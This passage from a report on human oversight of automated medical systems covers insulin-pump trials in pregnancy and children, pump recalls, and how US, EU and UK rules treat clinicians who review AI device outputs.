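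The reviewer would also have little independent evidence. She would have the same sensor reading the controller used, so she could catch a calculation error but not a faulty sensor. A finger-prick blood test would provide an independent reading, but checking every decision this way would take 288 tests a day, which nobody would accept.

### Who can see what

People still oversee these systems, but they do so at different times and with different information.

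| Person | What they can see | How soon they can act |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who selects the patient and sets the parameters | Medical history, pregnancy, other illnesses, usual insulin needs, the device's labelling | Before the first dose, then at each visit |
| Wearer, or the parent of a young child | Current glucose and its trend, alarms, meals, exercise, symptoms | Within minutes, if awake and able |
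| Clinician who reads the summary data | Weeks of averages and daily patterns | Weeks or months after the doses |

The wearer is the human on the loop, since the pump acts unless she intervenes. She has better independent evidence than many of the clinicians in earlier sections, because she knows what she ate and how she feels, and can do a finger-prick test when a reading seems wrong. But she is also part of the system she oversees. If she forgets to announce a meal, the controller works from incomplete information, and she may not realise that she caused the problem.

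The system may give the wearer a lot of control. In the British trial, users of CamAPS FX set their own glucose targets and could press "boost" or "ease-off" to temporarily increase or reduce insulin delivery. They had a training session on these functions, the alarms and troubleshooting.

A clinician can use a summary to find a setting that is wrong day after day, though not to judge a single dose. If glucose climbs at 3 a.m. every night, the background insulin rate may be too low at that hour. Correcting it improves thousands of later doses, so this is a far better use of her time than reviewing doses individually.

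Summaries are much worse at revealing rare faults. Suppose a software error sends glucose out of range twice a month, for two hours each time. Those four hours out of 720 lower the month's time in range by about half a percentage point. A clinician would take the drop for an ordinary fluctuation, although either episode could have put the patient in hospital.

### When the right settings keep changing

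Pregnancy makes reviewing the settings harder because insulin needs change quickly. They typically rise two- to threefold in the second and third trimesters and vary widely from day to day, according to *Use of Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System during Pregnancy*. The target glucose range is also stricter, at 63 to 140 mg/dL instead of the usual 70 to 180, because high glucose in the mother can harm the baby.

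The same reading and settings as in the worked example could belong to a woman with a target of 90 mg/dL whose insulin needs have grown 2.5 times since anyone last changed the settings. One unit now lowers her glucose by only 18 mg/dL, so she needs about 0.68 units. With the old settings, the controller would deliver 0.21 units, less than a third of that. The safety limit is also 0.21 units, so even a controller that had learned her new needs couldn't give her more until someone raised the limit.

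Clinicians and patients have struggled to keep up with these changes by hand. *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)* (2026), guidance in German, discusses an earlier pregnancy trial, CONCEPTT. At 24 weeks, women with ordinary pumps spent 5% less time in range than women who injected insulin, although the two groups had similar results in the first and third trimesters. The pump users' babies were also more likely to need intensive care. A later analysis found no difference in how the women ate, and the guidance concludes that the insulin doses were not adjusted adequately. This was a secondary analysis, so other differences between the women could have contributed.

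### Three trials in pregnancy

For years, most of the evidence on automated delivery in pregnancy came from small groups of patients. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (2025), an Italian position statement, cites 24 observational studies with a total of 243 pregnancies, or about ten each. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* (Chillakanti, Young and colleagues, 2024) reviews six women who used three kinds of system. Reports of this size can reveal an obvious danger, but they can't show whether the women would have done as well without automation.

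Three randomised trials now give better evidence. AiDAPT, a British trial, tested CamAPS FX (Lee, Collett and colleagues, *Automated closed-loop insulin delivery for the management of type 1 diabetes*, 2024). CRISTAL tested Medtronic's MiniMed 780G (Benhalima, Beunen and colleagues, *Comparing advanced hybrid closed loop therapy and standard insulin therapy*, 2024). CIRCUIT tested Control-IQ (Donovan, Lemieux and colleagues, *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy*, 2025).

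In each trial, both groups wore glucose sensors, and the comparison group injected insulin or used a pump. The table reports HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months.

| | AiDAPT | CRISTAL | CIRCUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | CamAPS FX | MiniMed 780G | Control-IQ |
| Setting | 9 UK clinics | 12 hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands | 14 centres in Canada and Australia |
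| Women randomised | 124 | 95 | 91 |
| Average HbA1c at the start | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Period measured | 16 weeks to delivery | Four periods between weeks 14 and 36 | Weeks 16 to 34 |
| Time in pregnancy range, automated | 68.2% | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Time in pregnancy range, standard care | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) | 10.5 (7.0 to 14.0) | 1.9 (−0.8 to 4.6) | 12.5 (9.5 to 15.6) |

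AiDAPT and CIRCUIT found that automated insulin delivery kept glucose in range for two and a half to three more hours a day. CRISTAL's overall difference could easily be due to chance, but women using the MiniMed spent less time with low glucose and more time in range overnight. None of the trials was large enough to show reliably whether the babies were healthier.

Severe problems were rare. AiDAPT recorded six episodes of severe hypoglycaemia with automation and five without, and one case of ketoacidosis in each group. CIRCUIT recorded one episode of severe hypoglycaemia and three of ketoacidosis. The hypoglycaemia and two of the ketoacidosis episodes occurred in the automated group.

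Many women still fall short of the international recommendation to spend more than 70% of the time in the pregnancy range. In AiDAPT, 47% of women using automation met this goal, compared with 11% of those without it. More than half of the women using the most adaptable of the three systems still needed further measures, such as different settings or help with meals.

### Why CRISTAL's result was different

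One possible reason is that the MiniMed's glucose target couldn't be set low enough. CamAPS FX users were advised to aim for 81 to 90 mg/dL from 16 to 20 weeks onwards. Chillakanti and colleagues note that the lowest available target in CRISTAL was 100 mg/dL. When AiDAPT's results came out, Medical Xpress (2023) reported the researchers' warning that the findings might not apply to systems with higher targets.

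In an editorial on CRISTAL, Helen Murphy and Eleanor Scott, who both worked on AiDAPT, also blame the system. According to medwireNews, their main argument is that women in CRISTAL benefited to a similar degree whatever their starting HbA1c. If good control at the outset had left little room for improvement, women with higher HbA1c should have gained more. AiDAPT also found a similar effect at different levels of HbA1c. But these comparisons involve small subgroups, and most women in CRISTAL began with fairly good control, so the trial provides little evidence about women who didn't.

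CIRCUIT makes the target a less convincing explanation. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Smart Insulin Tech Helps Pregnant Women with Type 1 Diabetes* (2025), participants were advised to use Control-IQ's sleep setting, its lowest target range, day and night. That setting aims for about 112 to 120 mg/dL. This is higher than the MiniMed's lowest target, yet the gain in CIRCUIT was the largest of the three trials.

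The comparison groups explain more of the difference between the trials' results. Women using automation spent similar amounts of time in range in all three trials (65.4% to 68.2%), but time in range with standard care varied from 50.3% in CIRCUIT to 63.2% in CRISTAL. Nearly all of CRISTAL's participants (95.8%) already used pumps when they enrolled, compared with about half of AiDAPT's.

CRISTAL's overnight gain of 6.6 percentage points amounted to 24 minutes, so its "night" lasted about six hours. Since the whole-day gain was only 1.9 points, the gain during the other 18 hours must have been about 0.3 points. The same calculation for AiDAPT gives a daytime gain of between 9 and 10 points. The women in CRISTAL therefore controlled their glucose about as well as the algorithm while they were awake, but not while they were asleep.

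Users' skill probably explains part of the difference, and the algorithm another part. CRISTAL's automated group started with better control than AiDAPT's but finished with slightly less time in range. CRISTAL's group spent 2.5% of the time below 63 mg/dL, while guidance allows up to 4%, so a somewhat lower glucose target might have been safe. Benhalima and colleagues call for changes to the algorithm for use in pregnancy.

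Chillakanti and colleagues report that women in CRISTAL were advised to work around the system's limits by entering more carbohydrate than they ate. If a woman who needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate eats 45 grams but enters 60, she gets 6 units instead of 4.5. This is an ingenious way to override the system, but it puts false information in her records. A clinician who later reads the summary sees a third more carbohydrate than she ate, and could misjudge her meal settings unless someone explains the discrepancy.

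### Choosing a system for a pregnant patient

*Technology advances in diabetes pregnancy* (2024) reports that there is no evidence that one hybrid system works better than another outside pregnancy. Systems that perform alike within the usual range may still differ in pregnancy, when the glucose target is lower and insulin needs are rising, so a clinician can't infer that the choice matters little there. She needs to know whether anyone has tested this system in pregnancy and which settings they used.

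For a long time, device labelling gave pregnant patients little help. According to Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system*, CamAPS FX was approved for use in pregnancy in Europe in March 2020, and the MiniMed 780G followed in July 2025. The FDA authorised CamAPS FX, including for use in pregnancy, in May 2024. In April 2026, Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared Control-IQ+ for pregnancy, making it the first system with such authorisation to be commercially available in the United States. The clearance applies only if the glucose sensor is also suitable for pregnancy.

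Clinicians were already using these systems outside their intended use. Stathi, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Hybrid Closed Loop Systems in Pregnancy*, reviewed 42 women at two British teaching hospitals between 2018 and 2023. They report that clinicians use all the commercially available algorithms in pregnancy, although Europe has licensed only two for it. This may be reasonable, because taking away a working system could be worse for the patient. But the clinician who chose the system had to make a judgement that the manufacturer and regulator had not yet made.

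Once a suitable system is running, frequent clinical contact may matter less. AiDAPT scheduled visits or calls every four weeks, or about once every 8,000 cycles. Women using automation made an average of 6.1 unscheduled contacts with staff, compared with 9.6 for women without it. During the trial, women using automation lowered their own glucose targets from an average of 102 to 93 mg/dL. A motivated wearer can therefore review some of the settings herself, at least with training and a trial team to call.

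### Small children and unusual insulin needs

Some of the best evidence for any unusual group comes from very young children. The review *Closed-loop systems* lists a trial of CamAPS FX in 74 children aged 1 to 7 and one of Control-IQ in 102 children aged 2 to 6. Time in the target glucose range rose by 8.7 and 12.4 percentage points more, respectively, than with the comparison treatments. Together, the trials recorded three episodes of severe hypoglycaemia with automation and one without, too few to show a difference in risk. A parent has to oversee the system for these children, who often can't describe their symptoms.

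People with low insulin needs have less margin for error because each unit of insulin lowers their glucose more. A common rule of thumb is that one unit lowers glucose, in mg/dL, by about 1,800 divided by the person's total daily dose.

| Units of insulin a day | Fall in glucose from one unit | Effect of half a unit too much |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 225 mg/dL | 112 mg/dL |
| 40 | 45 mg/dL | 22 mg/dL |
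| 200 | 9 mg/dL | 4 mg/dL |

An error that the man in the worked example might not notice could leave a small child unconscious. For someone who needs 200 units a day, underdosing is the more likely danger, because fixed limits on each dose may be too low. A pump that holds 200 units would also run out in a day.

The trials in young children give indirect evidence about low insulin needs, since small bodies use little insulin. They don't establish what happens in an adult who needs only 8 units because her pancreas still makes some insulin. Her own production may vary from day to day, and the controller can't measure it.

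Evidence for people on dialysis is thinner and comes mainly from small studies. The kidneys help clear insulin from the body, so a dose can last longer when they fail. If the controller assumes normal clearance, it will underestimate how much insulin from earlier doses is still active and may give too much. Insulin needs can also differ between dialysis days and other days, which a single set of parameters doesn't capture.

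Published experience with people who have delayed stomach emptying, a complication of diabetes, comes largely from case series. Their meal insulin can act before their food is absorbed. Suppose a woman announces a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and receives 6 units, but the food stays in her stomach for two hours. Her glucose falls, and the controller stops her background insulin. At 0.84 units an hour, this withholds only 1.7 units in two hours and can't remove the 6 units already under her skin. A smaller or later meal dose may work better, but she and her clinician have to know about the condition to choose one.

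### Faults that stop the insulin

In recent recalls, the largest harm came from a fault that wearers could easily notice. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps gave false blockage alarms and suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. As of 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026).

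Suspending delivery does no further harm when the blockage is real, since no insulin is getting through anyway, but after a false alarm it cuts off a working supply until somebody responds. A sleeping wearer may take hours to respond, and one who has dealt with several false alarms that week may have learned to respond slowly, as nurses do with sepsis alerts. The injury count can't show how often wearers restarted their pumps in time, because it covers only reported injuries.

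Other faults stopped insulin delivery and also cut off information to the wearer. In 2025, some Mobi pumps wrongly detected a motor problem and shut down, which also disconnected them from the glucose sensor and the phone app. The FDA listed four serious injuries as of 4 November. MedTech Dive reports that Tandem wrote to customers in October, before the FDA published its recall notice.

The FDA warned that a wiring fault in the speaker of Tandem's t:slim X2 pump could similarly stop insulin delivery and leave the wearer without current glucose readings. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries. A wearer could still use a finger-prick test, but she would first have to realise that her pump had stopped.

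### Faults that leave the pump running

A wearer is less likely to notice a fault if the pump appears to work normally. Control-IQ+ had a software defect that took effect after the sensor lost its connection for a while. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software filled in the trend wrongly and could deliver too much or too little insulin, according to ItsRecalled, which republishes FDA notices. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

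The wearer would see a plausible trend and a dose that matched it. She could suspect a problem only if her glucose later moved in an unexpected direction, which often happens without a device fault. An FDA notice covering 85 pumps, apparently for the same defect, included instructions to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and let the pump follow its programmed rates. Those rates are a useful fallback only if somebody has kept them up to date, so clinicians have another reason to review settings that the algorithm normally adjusts.

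A separate defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose in pumps paired with one type of sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. Requiring wearers to approve each correction dose might have caught some of these errors, since corrections are far less frequent than five-minute cycles. But wearers would also have had to approve every appropriate correction, including those at night.

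Mechanical faults can be just as hard to see. In May 2026, Insulet announced that some of its Omnipod pumps might have a small tear in the tube just above the skin. Insulin could leak out while the pump recorded a normal dose. Wearers might feel wetness, smell insulin or notice nothing. The fault didn't affect glucose sensors, so attentive wearers could still see their glucose rising and replace the pump. Insulet had received reports of 24 serious events and no deaths. It had corrected a different leak in March, which the Daily Hornet covered in *Insulet Recalls Omnipod 5 Insulin Pumps After 18 Serious Injuries Reported*.

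Insulet found the tear through its own product monitoring, and a clinic would have been very unlikely to find it. The company's notice covered about 7 million pumps. About 4.2 million of them had been used or had expired, which is about 175,000 for each serious report. Each pump lasts up to three days, so a clinic with 200 Omnipod wearers uses about 24,000 a year. If 8.5% of those came from the affected batches, the same share as in Insulet's worldwide production for 2025, the clinic would see a serious case about once every 80 years. The true interval could be much shorter if cases were under-reported, but even a clinic that saw ten times as many would wait about eight years for its first.

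## What US, EU and UK rules ask of the reviewing clinician

Regulators can order a manufacturer to look for faults like Insulet's torn tubes, but they have much less power over the clinician who reviews a device's output. Device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly binds manufacturers. It affects clinical review indirectly, through what manufacturers must design, test and print on the label. The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for the people hospitals assign to oversee an AI system, but those requirements don't yet apply to medical devices.

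### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if its purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
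2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

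The fourth criterion is only a test for exemption. If a program passes all four criteria, the FDA doesn't regulate it as a device. If it fails any of them, the manufacturer has to follow device rules, but the fourth criterion doesn't require anyone to review the authorised product's output. LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye check, fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs, and the FDA authorised it to work without a reviewer.

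The test also depends on what the manufacturer intends, so a program can qualify because it displays the reasons for each recommendation, even if the doctor never reads them.

Being able to review the basis of a recommendation also doesn't give a clinician independent evidence about the patient. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic because the patient's record lists no allergies. If the record is wrong, the doctor could follow the reasoning perfectly and still not know, and she would have to ask the patient to find out.

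Oximeters, ECG readers, mammography software and insulin pumps fail the first criterion because they process images or signals. Sepsis software might pass it if the software uses only laboratory results and occasional measurements, such as routine vital signs, because the FDA generally doesn't count occasional measurements as a pattern. But it would probably fail the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent.

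### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with another on 29 January. The law firm Covington considers the January revision a set of useful clarifications rather than a fundamental move towards deregulation.

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The new guidance is also more lenient on risk scores. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that it doesn't strictly rule them out, and gives several examples that the FDA will tolerate.

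The FDA pairs its examples with similar software that it would still oversee:

| Software for clinicians that the FDA would leave alone | Similar software that it would still oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
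| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

The concession on single recommendations could matter most for atypical patients. One treatment may be the only appropriate option for nearly everyone with a given set of symptoms, but a child with complex heart disease who takes several medicines may need a different one. A list of options would at least remind the doctor that alternatives exist. According to Covington, the FDA doesn't say how developers should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate, so their decision may depend on which patients they had in mind.

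The FDA also moved most of its discussion of time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. This has little effect on which products it regulates, but the reasoning is now more relevant to clinical review. The FDA argues that urgency increases automation bias because the clinician can't adequately consider other information. It doesn't specify how urgent a decision has to be.

Cooley calls this point controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The evidence for automation bias in medicine is much better than that citation suggests, as the experiments with mammograms and chest X-rays show. But those experiments didn't compare hurried readers with unhurried ones, so they don't show how much urgency worsens the bias.

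### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate new content such as text or images. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. The FDA invited comments until 19 October.

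*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on two axes. The first describes what the software does and has four levels: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The FDA may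 also place software for patients higher on the consequences axis, because patients are less able to check its output.

The first axis counts supervision by a clinician as lowering a device's risk. This makes sense if the clinician can detect errors. But the second readers who checked DERM's skin assessments were only slightly better than chance at identifying its mistakes, and a nurse with 109 sepsis alerts in a shift barely has time to read the charts. If the FDA adopted this framework without considering what the supervisor can see and how much time she has, a manufacturer could lower a device's risk rating by adding a review step that catches few errors.

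Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each position on the grid would require, or how the grid relates to existing device classes.

The FDA models its testing on how doctors qualify, through exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. A device would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge, safety and reliability, including whether it detects when its output is uncertain and leaves the decision to a clinician. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by using old patient records, running the device alongside normal care without letting its outputs affect treatment, or holding a prospective trial. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the tests and have independent clinicians review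 a sample of outputs.

Nobody tests a doctor on every kind of patient either. Patients rely on her general competence and her willingness to ask for help when a case is beyond her. The comparison works for software only if a device that defers correctly in a test also defers correctly for patients unlike those in the test, so a good average deferral score wouldn't be enough.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a pre-launch study measures one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

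Atypical patients could gain from the trade, because studies before launch usually include very few of them. But they would also bear more of the early risk, and random sampling of outputs would find few of the errors that affect them, as in the skin-check audit.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

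- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since a general warning about it didn't protect clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment. Clinicians can't reverse an output once a pump has delivered the insulin. The requirement for a safe state suits these pumps well, because they should fall back on their programmed background rates instead of stopping.

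Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every output. It generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. For a medical device, the provider has to match the oversight to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. An autonomous eye check could plausibly comply if staff can recognise unsuitable patients, disregard a result and stop using the device when something seems wrong.

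Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

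Together, the two articles cover knowledge of the system, authority to dispute its output and the ability to intervene, but not time, the fourth condition in Duke Health's summary. A hospital could give a well-trained radiologist full authority and ten seconds per scan, and an inspector who objected would have to argue that this was not "support" or that the oversight was not effective. The articles also don't explicitly require independent evidence about the patient. Being able to interpret an output correctly helps the radiologist understand what a score of 3 means, but not whether it was the right score for this woman's scan.

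### When the EU duties will apply to medical devices

An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This rule covers most AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment, but not devices in the lowest risk class that manufacturers can certify themselves.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, were due to start on 2 August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, took effect on 27 July and postponed the start to 2 August 2028 for these products and to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment software.

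Articles 14 and 26 therefore don't yet bind the makers of medical devices or the hospitals that use them. Even after the duties begin in August 2028, the Act will generally exempt systems already on the market until someone significantly changes their design. A hospital could therefore have two similar programs for reading scans, with the Act's oversight duties applying only to the newer one.

A separate reform could remove some of these duties before they start. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to EU device law that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, EU lawmakers take the Act's design requirements into account when they write detailed rules under the product's own law.

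Under the proposal, something like Article 14 could return through device law because it is one of the design requirements. Article 26 is not one of them, because it concerns the organisation that uses the system. If lawmakers adopted the proposal without adding a replacement, manufacturers might still have to design devices that people can oversee, but the AI Act would no longer require hospitals to assign trained people with the authority to oversee them.

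### The UK: oversight that weakens with use

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, AI devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which were not written mainly for such software. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been running a programme called the AI Airlock to test how well these rules work. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes work on seven products between April 2025 and March 2026.

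The MHRA concludes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. A manufacturer may list a clinician's review among the measures that make its device safe, but reviewers tend to check less as they come to trust the device. The MHRA therefore suggests that manufacturers monitor how people use a device and reassess human review when it becomes more or less effective, as they would any other safety measure.

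One of the products, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. Its precision in real use was 0.989. If this means that about 11 in every 1,000 statements were wrong, a doctor would read about 90 correct statements for each error and could easily conclude that careful reading was a waste of time.

The evidence for the MHRA's conclusion is modest. People at its workshops said that users may check less over time, but the programme report has no measurements of the same clinicians becoming less careful. The conclusion is consistent with the sepsis alerts that staff stopped acknowledging, and with what psychologists know about learned carelessness. Some of the MHRA's experts also warned against comparing AI with perfection, since clinicians couldn't guarantee that their own transcription was more than 99% accurate. They preferred a measure that combined the frequency and severity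 of errors, so that a wrong dose in a note would count far more than a misspelt street name.

Reviewers may also have to judge outputs they didn't expect. Without active safeguards, about 39% of TORTUS's real-world notes included content outside the product's intended purpose, and the safeguards reduced this to 20%. The MHRA was concerned with when a note-writing tool starts to influence diagnosis. A doctor who thinks she is proofreading a record of her conversation may not notice that she is also approving a clinical suggestion.

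The workshops considered using review time and how much clinicians edit as indirect signs of how carefully they check. These are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because review time also falls when staff become more skilled or the device improves. Averages are especially uninformative about atypical patients. A doctor who spends 20 seconds on every note can have a similar average to one who spends 15 seconds on routine notes and two minutes on unusual ones, although the second is probably reviewing better.

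### Reducing review in stages

A manufacturer can also reduce review deliberately. DeepX AI, another Airlock product, sorts skin lesions by cancer risk. In a simulation, participants considered whether the company could use a predetermined change control plan to reduce clinicians' confirmation of the device's results in stages. In such a plan, an assessor approves certain changes and the conditions for making them in advance, so the company doesn't need a new assessment for each one. The MHRA notes that these plans are not yet formally part of UK regulation.

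This is better than letting review decline unnoticed, because someone has to decide what evidence justifies each reduction. But the choice of evidence matters a great deal for rare groups. Suppose a company could stop having clinicians confirm its device's decisions once the device had assessed 299 skin cancers without missing one, which would show a miss rate of at most 1%. If fewer than 0.5% of those cancers were in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, as in British diagnoses generally, the 299 would include one or two at most. The plan would then end review for these patients with almost no evidence about them. A safer plan would set separate conditions for each group and keep review for any group that hadn't met them.

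The UK may soon apply a similar idea to authorisation itself. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA had launched a year earlier, set out its proposals in *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares the proposed staged authorisations to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions until it had proved safe enough for fuller authorisation.

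According to the health technology publication HTN, suitable routes would include partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. This should make the supervision more reliable, but it could make the evidence less representative if the qualifying providers are mostly large, well-equipped hospitals whose patients differ from those at the places that adopt the device later.

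The Commission made 44 recommendations. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes several that would affect reviewers. Manufacturers, hospitals and others would have clearer ways to report and share information about a device's performance. Hospitals would train their staff to use AI. Contracts would state which risk controls the manufacturer provides and which the hospital provides. This could prevent a manufacturer from relying on a clinician's review that the hospital never planned or paid for.

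On 6 October, the government confirmed that it would take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). This doesn't yet change what a clinician or manufacturer has to do. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says the MHRA's response makes no immediate legal changes and leaves the detail of many reforms to be worked out. It lists ten priorities for the next year, including risk controls for real-world use, staff training, and fair access and outcomes for underserved populations.

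### What the rules provide for atypical patients

| Rules | Provision for atypical patients | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on exempt software | Describe the data behind the algorithm, and any groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable | Recommendation |
| US discussion paper on generative AI | Test performance across groups, including by dialect and literacy, and test dosing for patients with kidney problems | None |
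| EU device law | State the intended patients and any contraindications | Binding now |
| EU AI Act | Use sufficiently representative data and, when appropriate, state performance for specific groups | Due to bind new devices from August 2028 |
| UK Airlock and National Commission | Explore how to monitor rare diseases and different skin tones, and give priority to underserved populations | No new legal duty yet |

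The American guidance on exempt software is unusually specific. It recommends telling clinicians about untested groups and displaying missing or unexpected data for the patient. But the FDA doesn't assess this software before sale, so it won't normally check whether the manufacturer has done this well. The guidance also doesn't recommend testing the missing groups, so a company that never studied people on dialysis can follow it by telling clinicians that they weren't studied.

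Such a warning still helps a clinician who knows that her patient belongs to the group, but it doesn't tell her whether the output is likely to be too high or too low.

The AI Act sets a stricter standard for data, but a representative dataset can still include very few atypical patients. If one person in 1,000 has an unusual anatomy, a representative set of 5,000 scans contains about five from such patients. Even if the device reads all five correctly, its true error rate for these patients could be as high as 45%. To show that the device works for them, a manufacturer would have to collect far more of their scans than a representative sample contains.

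Regulators can limit the gap in a device's accuracy between groups, as the FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters would, but only for groups large enough to test. In the UK, the Airlock examined this problem with Eye2Gene, which detects inherited eye diseases too rare to provide much data for monitoring. For DeepX AI, it considered whether data from other countries could make up for the shortage of British patients with some skin tones. This could provide enough cases, but differences in cameras, clinics and referral practices might make foreign results a poor guide to British ones.

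None of the provisions in the table requires closer review of patients for whom the device is more likely to be wrong. NICE does recommend a second read for patients with darker skin, but this is guidance for the NHS and not a condition of DERM's authorisation.

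## The dispute over requiring a clinician to review every output

A rule that a clinician must review every output would cover atypical patients without anyone having to identify them first. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians don't go quite that far, but both hold that AI should support physicians rather than act alone, according to Medical Economics. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of physicians surveyed by Sermo, an online network for doctors, said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Doctors have an interest in keeping that authority, so the survey is weak evidence that keeping it makes patients safer.

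### The case for reviewing everything

Clinicians often have information about a patient that the device never received. HealthExec's *AI experts to med students* quotes Ravi Parikh, a physician and medical ethicist, who treats an algorithm's output as one piece of evidence among others, such as laboratory results and how the patient looks. Suppose software flags a shadow on a chest X-ray as possible cancer. The patient tells his doctor that he had surgery on that lung abroad 20 years ago, which isn't in his record. A better algorithm wouldn't solve this problem, because its input still wouldn't include the surgery.

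This is a good reason for review by someone who talks to the patient or knows their history, but a weaker one for review by a specialist who has only the information the device had, like the second readers who check DERM's skin assessments.

Manufacturers also can't test every kind of rare patient in advance. Suppose there are 20 characteristics that might confuse a device, and each affects 2% of patients. There are 1,140 ways to combine three of them. If the characteristics occur independently, any one combination affects eight patients in a million. Even showing an error rate of at most 5% for one combination would take 59 error-free cases, and finding that many patients would mean searching about 7.4 million people. Real conditions cluster, so some combinations are much more common, but many would still go untested.

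A clinician can use her knowledge of how the body works, for example that failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, to reason about a patient unlike any she has met. But if unusual conditions are already in patients' records, a hospital could send only those patients to a clinician. The argument for reviewing everyone therefore depends on patients whom nobody has yet recognised as atypical.

Finally, someone has to answer to the patient. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that accountability can't be automated and that a person must keep meaningful authority. It also warns that a human in the loop may be responsible in name only for a decision the system has in practice already made.

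A clinician can answer for a decision without checking every output behind it. A family doctor who can't grade a retina herself can still explain why she uses an autonomous eye check, apologise for a missed case and arrange a specialist's examination.
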